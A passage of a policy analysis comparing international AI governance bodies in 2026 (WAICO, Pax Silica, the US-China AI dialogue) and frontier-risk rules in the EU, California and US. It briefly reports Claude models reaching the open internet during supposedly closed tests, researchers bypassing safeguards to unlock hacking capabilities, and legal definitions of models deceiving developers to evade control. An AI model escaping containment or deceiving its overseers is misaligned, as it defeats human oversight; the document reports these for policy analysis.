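WAICO's relationship with the UN is ambiguous. Its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres's presence at the ceremony suggests that he did not see it as hostile. But China's 2023 initiative supported talks within the UN on a new institution, and China has now founded one outside the UN. WAICO's main task is capacity-building, which UN members also assigned to the UN in two resolutions and the Global Digital Compact. The two efforts could complement each other, since poor countries need far more training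 and computing power than either is likely to provide. Sun and Zhou report only that WAICO will explore cooperation with the UN and other organisations.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (NPC Standing Committee, 2026, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*). China was the first country to do so, and WAICO had 38 founding members by then, according to Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The foreign ministry's spokesman was still talking about getting the organisation running.

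*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, justifies this haste by arguing that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries have far too little say in it. The UN advisory body's 2024 comparison of AI initiatives showed that the complaint about developing countries is well founded, and it also helps to explain WAICO's appeal. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Fragmentation is a weaker argument for WAICO, because a new organisation adds to the number of bodies and can reduce fragmentation only if it works closely with the existing ones.

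### Pax Silica and its statement on AI

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed its non-binding declaration that day: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Israel also belong to the network of testing institutes, but Pax Silica has a very different purpose. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes cooperation on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. The members want to depend less on vulnerable supply chains and expand production in countries they trust.

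Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth signatories of Pax Silica, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). India joined on 20 February 2026, during the week of the New Delhi AI summit. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, as a member of the American delegation. The summit, which was open to nearly every country, therefore also gave the United States an opportunity to enlarge a much more selective group.

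Tanner and colleagues report that ten more partners joined Pax Silica around its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. This brought the total to 24, and ITIF counted 25 by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three Pax Silica projects worth between $1 million and $50 million, using funds that it had taken over from an earlier American semiconductor programme. The money would pay for a digital platform that checks where semiconductors, critical minerals and AI equipment come from, so that approved goods can move through ports faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities would try it first. If the pilot succeeds, the department plans to extend it to other members.

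At the June summit the United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate text, reproduced in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its three priorities are regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and private investment in data centres and AI models. The signatories also plan to explore joint exports of their "AI stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a complete AI system.

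MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This summary makes the declaration sound somewhat more demanding than it is. The signatories use the words "support", "aim" and "plan", but they do not promise to repeal or reject any particular rule. The declaration does not mention safety or risk, and its only words on the quality of AI systems are "secure" and "trusted".

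### Who belongs to which

On a first reading of the membership lists, WAICO and Pax Silica divide the major powers more clearly than any other pair of AI forums. China and Russia are in WAICO, while the United States, the EU, Japan, India and the United Kingdom are in Pax Silica.

Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration and the AI statement in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Some membership lists also place Singapore in both, but China did not name it as a signatory in its July announcements.

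Kazakhstan's reasons for joining both were largely economic. Madiyev hoped that Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and access to partners' markets, and his government emphasised the country's critical minerals and energy. The president has also described plans for a new city that would attract global technology companies, "first of all, from China", according to Akorda, the presidency's website. This resembles forum shopping, except that Kazakhstan did not have to choose. Its membership of both shows that neither side demands exclusive loyalty, but the two sides need not be cooperating, since Kazakhstan can deal with each separately.

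The wider pattern of membership also blurs the division.

| State | Organisation joined | Role elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Both | Its AI minister sits on a commission of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency |
| El Salvador | Pax Silica | Co-chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue in July 2026 |
| South Korea | Pax Silica | Will co-chair the second Dialogue in May 2027 |
| India | Pax Silica | Hosted the New Delhi summit; belongs to the OECD's AI partnership |
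| Brazil | WAICO | Belongs to the OECD's AI partnership |
| Serbia | WAICO | Belongs to the OECD's AI partnership |
| Indonesia | WAICO | Belongs to the G7's Hiroshima Friends Group |
| Vietnam | WAICO | Belongs to the G7's Hiroshima Friends Group |

El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue in Geneva, and another Pax Silica member will co-chair the next session. Joining the US-led group has evidently not meant adopting the US government's hostility to the UN's role. Even the United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. WAICO's members are also active in Western-led institutions.

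The BRICS group of large emerging economies is also split. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Iran and Ethiopia signed the WAICO agreement, but India and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica. About 130 of the UN's 193 members belong to neither organisation.

The actor constellation has still become more conflictive than in 2024, because China and the United States each now lead an organisation that the other has not joined. Many countries belong to both organisations, which makes a complete split unlikely, but most of these countries have no frontier AI developer and cannot settle disputes between the two leading powers.

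### The founding texts side by side

Comparing the WAICO agreement with the AI statement is the better way to assess whether the two organisations' norms conflict, because the Pax Silica declaration is mainly about supply chains.

| Subject | WAICO agreement | Pax Silica's AI statement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A treaty that members sign and ratify | A joint statement of aims |
| Main purpose | International cooperation on AI and its global governance | Prosperity and economic security |
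| Safety | Development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" | "Secure and trusted" AI |
| Access | Wider access to AI technologies and services | Wider access to computing power; joint exports to partners |
| Open models | Support for open-source software | Support for both open and closed models |
| Technical standards | Harmonisation and interoperability | No provision |
| United Nations | Follows the purposes of the UN Charter | No provision |

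The Pax Silica and WAICO texts do not strictly contradict each other, and Kazakhstan, which has signed both, can honour one without breaking the other. The texts are closer on regulation than the two governments' rhetoric suggests. Pax Silica's partners favour light rules, and Sun and Zhou report that joining WAICO will not place unnecessary restrictions on a country's AI development. Neither text obliges a government to make its AI developers work more safely.

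The clearest difference is over global governance, which WAICO exists to promote and the United States has repeatedly rejected. But the AI statement does not include that rejection, and a government could sign it while supporting a strong UN. The dispute is between American policy and the Chinese-led organisation, much like the American dispute with the UN, and it has not become part of Pax Silica's rules.

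Most of the rivalry is over influence and supply. Each side wants other countries to buy its technology, and the United States also wants minerals and factories that do not depend on China. One side's gain can be the other's loss, but they can compete this way without having incompatible rules, just as two companies can compete for the same customer under the same law.

Supply arrangements could turn into a conflict of norms if members used them to deny technology to outsiders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers call Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain. American restrictions on technology for China have so far been national policy. If Pax Silica's members adopted them jointly, an international body's aim would hinder WAICO's goal of wider access, which would be a broad contradiction. Pax Silica's declared purpose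 of reducing its members' own dependence does not amount to such a contradiction.

Technical standards are another possible source of conflict. WAICO plans to harmonise them, while the Pax Silica platform would need its own requirements for proving where goods come from. If the two groups required different certificates or specifications for the same equipment, suppliers would have to make separate versions or choose one market. Competing standards for AI models would be a more serious problem for frontier risk, but neither group has published any so far.

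### How much the two organisations do

A common interpretation is that the two bodies entrench rival blocs. Tanner and colleagues see the summer's meetings as evidence of a widening divide between the United States and China, and of Chinese ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure. The academic study of WAICO mentioned earlier also describes it as competitive regime creation. This argument applies regardless of what the organisations have achieved so far, because once a body has a headquarters, a budget and staff, its members have reasons to take new problems to it, and officials on each side may lose the habit of working with the other.

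A more sceptical view is that Pax Silica and WAICO have little substance. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists criticisms that the American initiative is non-binding, unfocused, too centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, because it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Bean still defends it as the best-placed grouping of its kind. WAICO has similar weaknesses. It has a treaty and a city for its headquarters, but its most tangible benefit so far is China's offer of training places, which China could have made without a new organisation.

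The sceptical view describes 2026 better. Pax Silica's three projects total at most $150 million, WAICO was still preparing to start work in November, and neither has yet taken a decision that obstructs the other. But they may develop differently. A treaty that China has ratified will probably outlast changes in its members' governments, while Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration and American funding and could shrink quickly under a different president. The fear of blocs is therefore more persuasive about the future than about 2026, and the best test of it will be what each body does about standards and access.

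A more immediate weakness is that both organisations have said nothing about severe risks. Neither set up joint testing or a way to report incidents, though both could have. The American and Chinese governments took up those risks in direct talks in 2026 rather than through either organisation.

### The summits in Beijing and Washington

China and the United States held the first round of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue lapsed after Trump returned to office, and the second round never took place, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

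Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks on AI. Trump said they had discussed working together on "guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led for the American side, gave the most detail on what this might involve. He wanted a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", and was mainly concerned about terrorists and criminals.

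This was a shrewd choice of subject, because both governments would suffer if a criminal group used a powerful model to attack banks. According to the Fudan University analysis, such a protocol would not restrict either state's behaviour, which makes agreement easier but also limits its value. A protocol against terrorists would not help if a model escaped its developer's control, or if one government took risks in a race with the other.

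It is also in tension with what both countries support elsewhere. The WAICO agreement and Pax Silica's AI statement both favour open models, which are also available to the criminals Bessent wants to stop. This hardly matters for ordinary models, but releasing the most capable ones openly would make his aim harder to achieve. Any serious protocol would therefore have to establish which models are too dangerous to release.

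The Beijing summit also showed that disputes over supply can be negotiated. The United States approved sales of up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each to about ten Chinese companies. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, partly because China was wary of the conditions, which included American testing of the chips and a share of the revenue for the US government. Fudan University considers chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. This is a Chinese perspective, but the approvals do suggest that the two governments can compete over technology and still discuss risk.

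Xi made a return visit to Washington in September. The visit led to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet cited in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before, when the United States proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

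The White House did not explain what counts as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. These details will largely determine whether the channel is useful. A government may not want to reveal that one of its companies has lost control of a model or that thieves have stolen one, and without an agreed definition it can decide that an event does not qualify. A government that receives a warning might also suspect it is a pretext or an attempt to gather intelligence. Even so, the channel would still help if one country needed to explain quickly that an attack by an AI agent was not deliberate.

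The two sides do not seem to use the same name for these talks. The White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term. China's foreign ministry announced a "government-to-government dialogue on AI" in May, and its spokesman still referred to artificial intelligence when he discussed WAICO in November. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but Trump uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is not evidence that the dialogue is about loss of control.

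### November, APEC and the G20

The two governments planned to hold the next exchange by November 2026. It is unclear whether that exchange took place on time or what it produced, so the dialogue can be judged only by what they agreed in September.

Both countries also belong to APEC and the G20, and in 2026 China chaired APEC while the United States chaired the G20. China scheduled an APEC meeting of digital and AI ministers for 23 July and a high-level AI forum for the next day. Tanner and colleagues list a ministerial statement and an initiative on AI development among the expected results. Most of the programme was about growth, data and AI literacy, which are close to the priorities China gave WAICO. The meetings took place in the same city as the signing, a week later. It is unclear whether the APEC leaders' meeting in November added anything on AI.

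China used its position as chair to promote its agenda for AI, but the United States, which chairs the G20, has asked that group not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Both powers had accepted the G20's 2019 AI principles, so the G20 could have been a natural place to connect their bilateral talks with a wider group of countries.

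### Direct talks as cooperation and as fragmentation

The bilateral talks are plainly cooperative. They revived a lapsed dialogue and address a danger that neither WAICO nor Pax Silica covers. Within three months of the WAICO signing, the leaders of the two rival organisations agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. This agreement is strong evidence against calling the whole architecture conflictive.

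The talks also fragment international AI governance further, because they have no formal link to the UN panel, the summits or the testing institutes. Countries whose banks or power grids might suffer in an AI incident have no access to the talks and no right to know what is discussed. Kratsios wants to keep it this way, and Stan quotes his warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

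A small channel makes sense because neither government would share sensitive information about its most capable models in a meeting of 193 countries, and because two officials can act faster than a committee in an emergency. The objection is that the channel has no connection with other forums. The two governments could keep individual warnings secret and still share their definition of an incident, or tell the UN Dialogue in May 2027 which kinds of risk they had discussed. The testing institutes could then develop methods for detecting such incidents.

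The US government is likely to have more influence than China's over whether the talks add to the multilateral forums or replace them. China has kept supporting the UN and has ratified WAICO while it talks to the United States. The US government has discouraged the G20 from taking up AI and opposed the UN's scientific panel, so the bilateral dialogue may be the only international forum on severe AI risks that it fully supports. If so, other governments will have to go through the US or China to influence decisions made in the talks.

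## Frontier risk: where the gaps and contradictions are

The incident channel between the United States and China covers one task in managing frontier risk, warning another government when something has gone wrong. Governments also need a shared scientific assessment, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests before release, limits on development, checks on whether developers comply, and rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

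| Task | International forum that performs it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel | Complement, with some duplication |
| Danger thresholds | None; ministers planned them at Seoul, but companies still set their own | Gap |
| Testing before release | None; the testing network improves methods, and national institutes test models separately | Gap, and a broad contradiction over access |
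| Incident reporting | The US-China channel, for two governments only | Gap for all other countries |
| Limits on development | None; companies promised at Seoul to halt at thresholds they set themselves | Gap |
| Checks on compliance | None; the OECD publishes companies' reports without assessing them | Gap |
| Rules for open-weight models | None; the UN discusses them, while WAICO and Pax Silica's AI statement support open models | Gap, and a possible broad contradiction |

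Six of the seven tasks have a gap, and duplication is rare because two forums cannot duplicate work that neither does. Duplication could still develop in testing methods. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and benchmarks. The network of state testing institutes already does similar work.

Some governments perform these tasks at home. Their laws fall outside the international architecture, but they show what a forum would have to reconcile.

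### One release under four sets of rules

Suppose an American company with several billion dollars in annual revenue uses 2 × 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train a model. The model turns out to be very good at finding software flaws, and the company plans to sell access to it worldwide. These are its main obligations:

| Stage | European Union | California | US federal framework | International commitments |
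|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Technical documentation, evaluation of systemic risks and, under the code of practice, a report to the AI Office | A published framework for catastrophic risks | Up to 30 days of government access | Assessment against the company's own thresholds |
| On release | A public summary of the training content | A transparency report that summarises the risk assessments | Early access for partners selected with the government | A public report on capabilities and limits |
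| After an incident | A report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing in the order | Sharing of information "as appropriate" |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A civil penalty | None | None |

The EU's AI Act has the most legal force. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyber offence, loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to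 Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The code of practice is voluntary, but under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. The incident deadlines in the table come from *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and comply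 with a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards for these risks.

That last duty turns part of the Seoul commitments into law, with a civil penalty for a company that breaks its own framework. But developers still choose their own thresholds, and SB 53 omits the Seoul promise to halt if safeguards fall short.

The federal framework comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

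The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Some evidence supports this view. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

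### Looking for contradictions in the example

The company in the example can meet all these obligations at once. Where deadlines differ, it can meet the shortest. It can let the US government examine the model, send its report to the AI Office and publish the Californian report on the day of release. None of the rules requires it to release a model that another rule requires it to withhold.

Conflicts between disclosure and secrecy come closest to a strict contradiction. SB 53 requires the company to publish summaries of its risk assessments, but the federal government may want details of the model's hacking ability kept secret. The law allows developers to redact information to protect national security or comply with federal law. The EU's requirements are harder to reconcile with American secrecy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report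 to the AI Office should cover external evaluations. If the NSA shared a classified assessment with the company, the company could not lawfully pass it on to European officials. The AI Office could avoid the contradiction by accepting a report without the assessment, but it would then know less about the model than the US government did.

The incident rules differ in what they cover as well as in their deadlines. Suppose thieves copy the model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt. Under the EU code, the company would probably have five days to report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach. Under SB 53, theft of the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the company might not have to report it to California.

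In September 2026 Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Under SB 53, an incident that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic harm usually counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to elicit deception, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such near misses may be the best warning available before a serious accident, but no forum collects reports of them from all frontier developers.

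Tanner and colleagues report that participants in an April 2026 discussion attributed most of the divergence between AI rules to language and infrastructure, so disagreement about goals is probably not the obstacle to a common system. The participants suggested shared definitions that would distinguish near misses from failures. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an incident, and the OECD has a taxonomy that other governments could adopt. Incident reporting therefore looks like one of the easier gaps to close, at least among allies.

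### Thresholds measured in computation

The example company's model falls under both the EU and Californian rules because it exceeds both thresholds. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total.

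A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would be at five times the European threshold and half the Californian one. Such a model would not be unusual. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), released on 4 December 2026, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the further statement that "in many cases they used considerably less", and reports a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning.

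Most of Anthropic's 2026 models could therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. If so, the company would not have to publish a Californian transparency report for them or report their critical safety incidents to the state, though SB 53 encourages developers to report such incidents voluntarily. The EU's stricter rules would still apply to any of these models above 10^25 operations. Anthropic's largest models may exceed both thresholds, according to a reply to backslashN's post.

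This difference is not a contradiction, because a company can obey the EU's rules and have no obligations under California's. It does show how quickly a threshold based on computation can become outdated. Computation is a useful measure because developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. But better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models each year.

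The EU can correct for this more easily than California. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, which may require additional legislation.

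The federal threshold measures capability directly, which avoids the problem with computation. But it covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. It is also classified, so other governments can't adopt it or check whether it is too high. An international threshold would ideally combine the early warning that computation provides with published tests of several dangerous capabilities.

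The weakness of computation as a measure of risk also matters for proposed treaties. backslashN worries that many plans for international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and that smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A training run below 10^26 operations is still very large, and doing it efficiently also requires experienced staff and many earlier experiments. But the concern is a good reason for governments not to base a treaty on one number.

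### The June 2026 export-control order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. The order is the hardest case for judging whether national policy on frontier risk contradicts what governments have agreed internationally.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest legal account. According to public reporting, officials acted after an American company told them that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to powerful hacking capabilities. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls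 on both models 18 days after imposing them, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the technology would be diverted (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The order was legally novel because the department treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology and remote access to the model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. American officials often send companies private letters restricting chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls an order against every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

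The order conflicted with allies' access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that European governments, companies and research institutions lost access without notice, as did NATO. British officials asked for an exemption and were told there was "zero chance" of one. The EU had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself.

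While the order was in force, the United States hosted the June Pax Silica summit and signed its statement on wider access and joint exports. Many of Pax Silica's members have since sought reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues. The order and the statement are legally compatible because the statement contains only aims. But cutting off partners makes those aims harder to achieve, so there was a broad contradiction between American policy and a text the United States was promoting.

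The order also conflicted with the testing plan from Bletchley, because foreign institutes cannot test a model they are barred from using. The US government could argue that the plan allowed for security concerns and that a reported failure of safeguards was one. This argument would justify a delay more easily than a ban covering the closest allies' security agencies.

The order did not clash with allies' rules, but only because of timing. The AI Office gained its power to demand access to models on 2 August, about a month after the controls ended. If it had demanded access while the order was in force, and Washington had refused a licence, Anthropic could not have obeyed both. This would have been a strict contradiction between European and American law, not between two international forums, and no forum would have had the authority to resolve it.

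Europe and the United States largely agreed on the danger. Euronews quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the new generation of models raises "serious cybersecurity concerns that need to be addressed". The two sides disagreed over who could decide to withdraw a model and on what evidence.

The Commerce Department's action can reasonably be defended. If a model's safeguards had really failed, someone needed to be able to stop its use quickly, and no international body had the power to do so. But Anthropic argued that the flaw affected only one cybersecurity capability in a single instance. The government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the shutdown was a necessary precaution or an overreaction.

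*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this secrecy with the AI Office's powers, which are based on published law. RUSI also considers European practice incomplete as a model. Under the EU code, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code does not define the term, and companies hesitate to give the AI Office access because it can fine them.

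### Allied testing after the order

Access remained uneven after the controls ended. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Next Web, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had access. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after a long negotiation.

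Anthropic gave no public explanation, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. The evidence for a general policy is weak so far, because the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only days earlier. But these cases show how fragile voluntary testing is. The American testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with at least five leading developers, all of them American, while foreign institutes depend on the goodwill of the same companies and, since June, perhaps of the US government.

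The federal framework could make this worse. It gives the US government access before other trusted partners and a say in choosing them. Early access could support joint testing if American officials include allied institutes among those partners. If officials leave the institutes out, the framework will defeat the purpose of the Bletchley testing plan, even though no rule forbids cooperation.

### Chinese frameworks and draft export controls

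Chinese official texts describe many of the same dangers as Western ones. The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee released in September 2025, covers the possibility that AI could help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or escape human control. Participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues noted that the risk categories of the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) also appear in Chinese AI law.

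Participants agreed less on how seriously the Chinese government takes the most extreme risks. Some expected it to act only once there was evidence of artificial general intelligence. Others thought that recent frontier models and American actions had already begun to change its position. China and Western governments describe the danger in compatible terms, but that does not mean they would stop the same model. They have no shared thresholds or tests that would let them find out.

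China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

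These controls would disrupt foreign access much less than the American order did. They do not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which the Commerce Department treated as exports in June, so a foreign institute could still test a Chinese model remotely. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. It applies general rules to a list of technologies, whereas the American order named one company.

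The draft conflicts somewhat with China's wish to spread AI through WAICO, because a developing country that wanted to run a restricted model on its own servers might have to wait for a Chinese licence. The conflict would be broad if the commerce ministry refused many applications, but the exemptions and simplified licensing for open-source exports suggest that the ministry wants to control only part of the trade. The draft does not contradict any international rule on frontier risk, because none exists.

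### Models that nobody can recall

The June order could stop the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published their weights, users could have kept their copies. Governments therefore need to decide before release how to handle dangerous open-weight models, since neither an incident channel nor an emergency order can retrieve them afterwards.

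The EU has the clearest rule on free and open-source models. It exempts their providers from some documentation duties unless the models have systemic risk. SB 53 also covers making a frontier model available for modification or copying, so a developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases the weights. Neither law bans open release, though a developer might find a model with removable safeguards hard to reconcile with its own risk framework.

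The gap matters more as open models improve. RUSI reports that some are approaching frontier systems on cybersecurity tests, although closed models still do better on the hardest work. It also warns that governments focus too much on access to closed models and may neglect capabilities that are already widely available. Chinese companies have released many of the leading open models, but Tanner and colleagues report that commercial pressure is moving some of these companies towards staged releases and a mix of open and closed models.

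Under a common rule, governments could test only the most capable open-weight models before release and let developers publish the rest freely. This would preserve most of the access that WAICO and Pax Silica both favour. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants suggested that the United States and China might cooperate on responding to incidents with open-weight models, but a response after release can only limit the damage.

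### Developers ask for limits

In late 2026 some developers began to call for limits that governments had not set. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

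OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as one way to define the steps. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, its first stage of training, and lower values mean better prediction. The model's loss, L, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to each actual next word or word fragment, and its perplexity is e^L. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely options.

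Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. An advantage of perplexity over computation as a measure is that it reflects improvements in training methods as well as the number of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity much better than computation alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

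Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But he warned that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss would also be easy to game and could push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. These problems are serious for a single limit, but less serious if perplexity is one of several measurements. Companies would also need to test their models on the same text, or their numbers would not be comparable.

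Someone has to check that companies respect a limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. This would improve on a questionnaire that nobody checks, but Anthropic would still decide whom to admit and could end the arrangement.

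Companies also have a stake in where these limits are set. A limit just above the leading companies' current models would do them little harm and might hold back competitors, much as Vance argued in Paris about safety regulation. This is a reason for governments to set or at least approve the limits. The proposals still have some value, since both companies have published sensitive information that could help their competitors.

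### Which forum could take up the limits?

No existing forum has the right members, the technical ability and the political support to agree on limits and check them.

- **The US-China dialogue** includes the two governments with nearly all the frontier developers. It is the best place to negotiate a limit, but it excludes every other country.
- **The testing network** has the skills to compare perplexity and other measurements. It has no Chinese member and no mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable.
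- **The Geneva summit in June 2027** could bring both powers and the developers together and revive the work on thresholds that began in Seoul. Its declaration would almost certainly be voluntary.
- **The UN Dialogue in May 2027** could give countries without frontier developers a say, but the United States rejects the UN's role.
- **The OECD's reporting system** could publish the companies' figures in a common format, but only for developers outside China.

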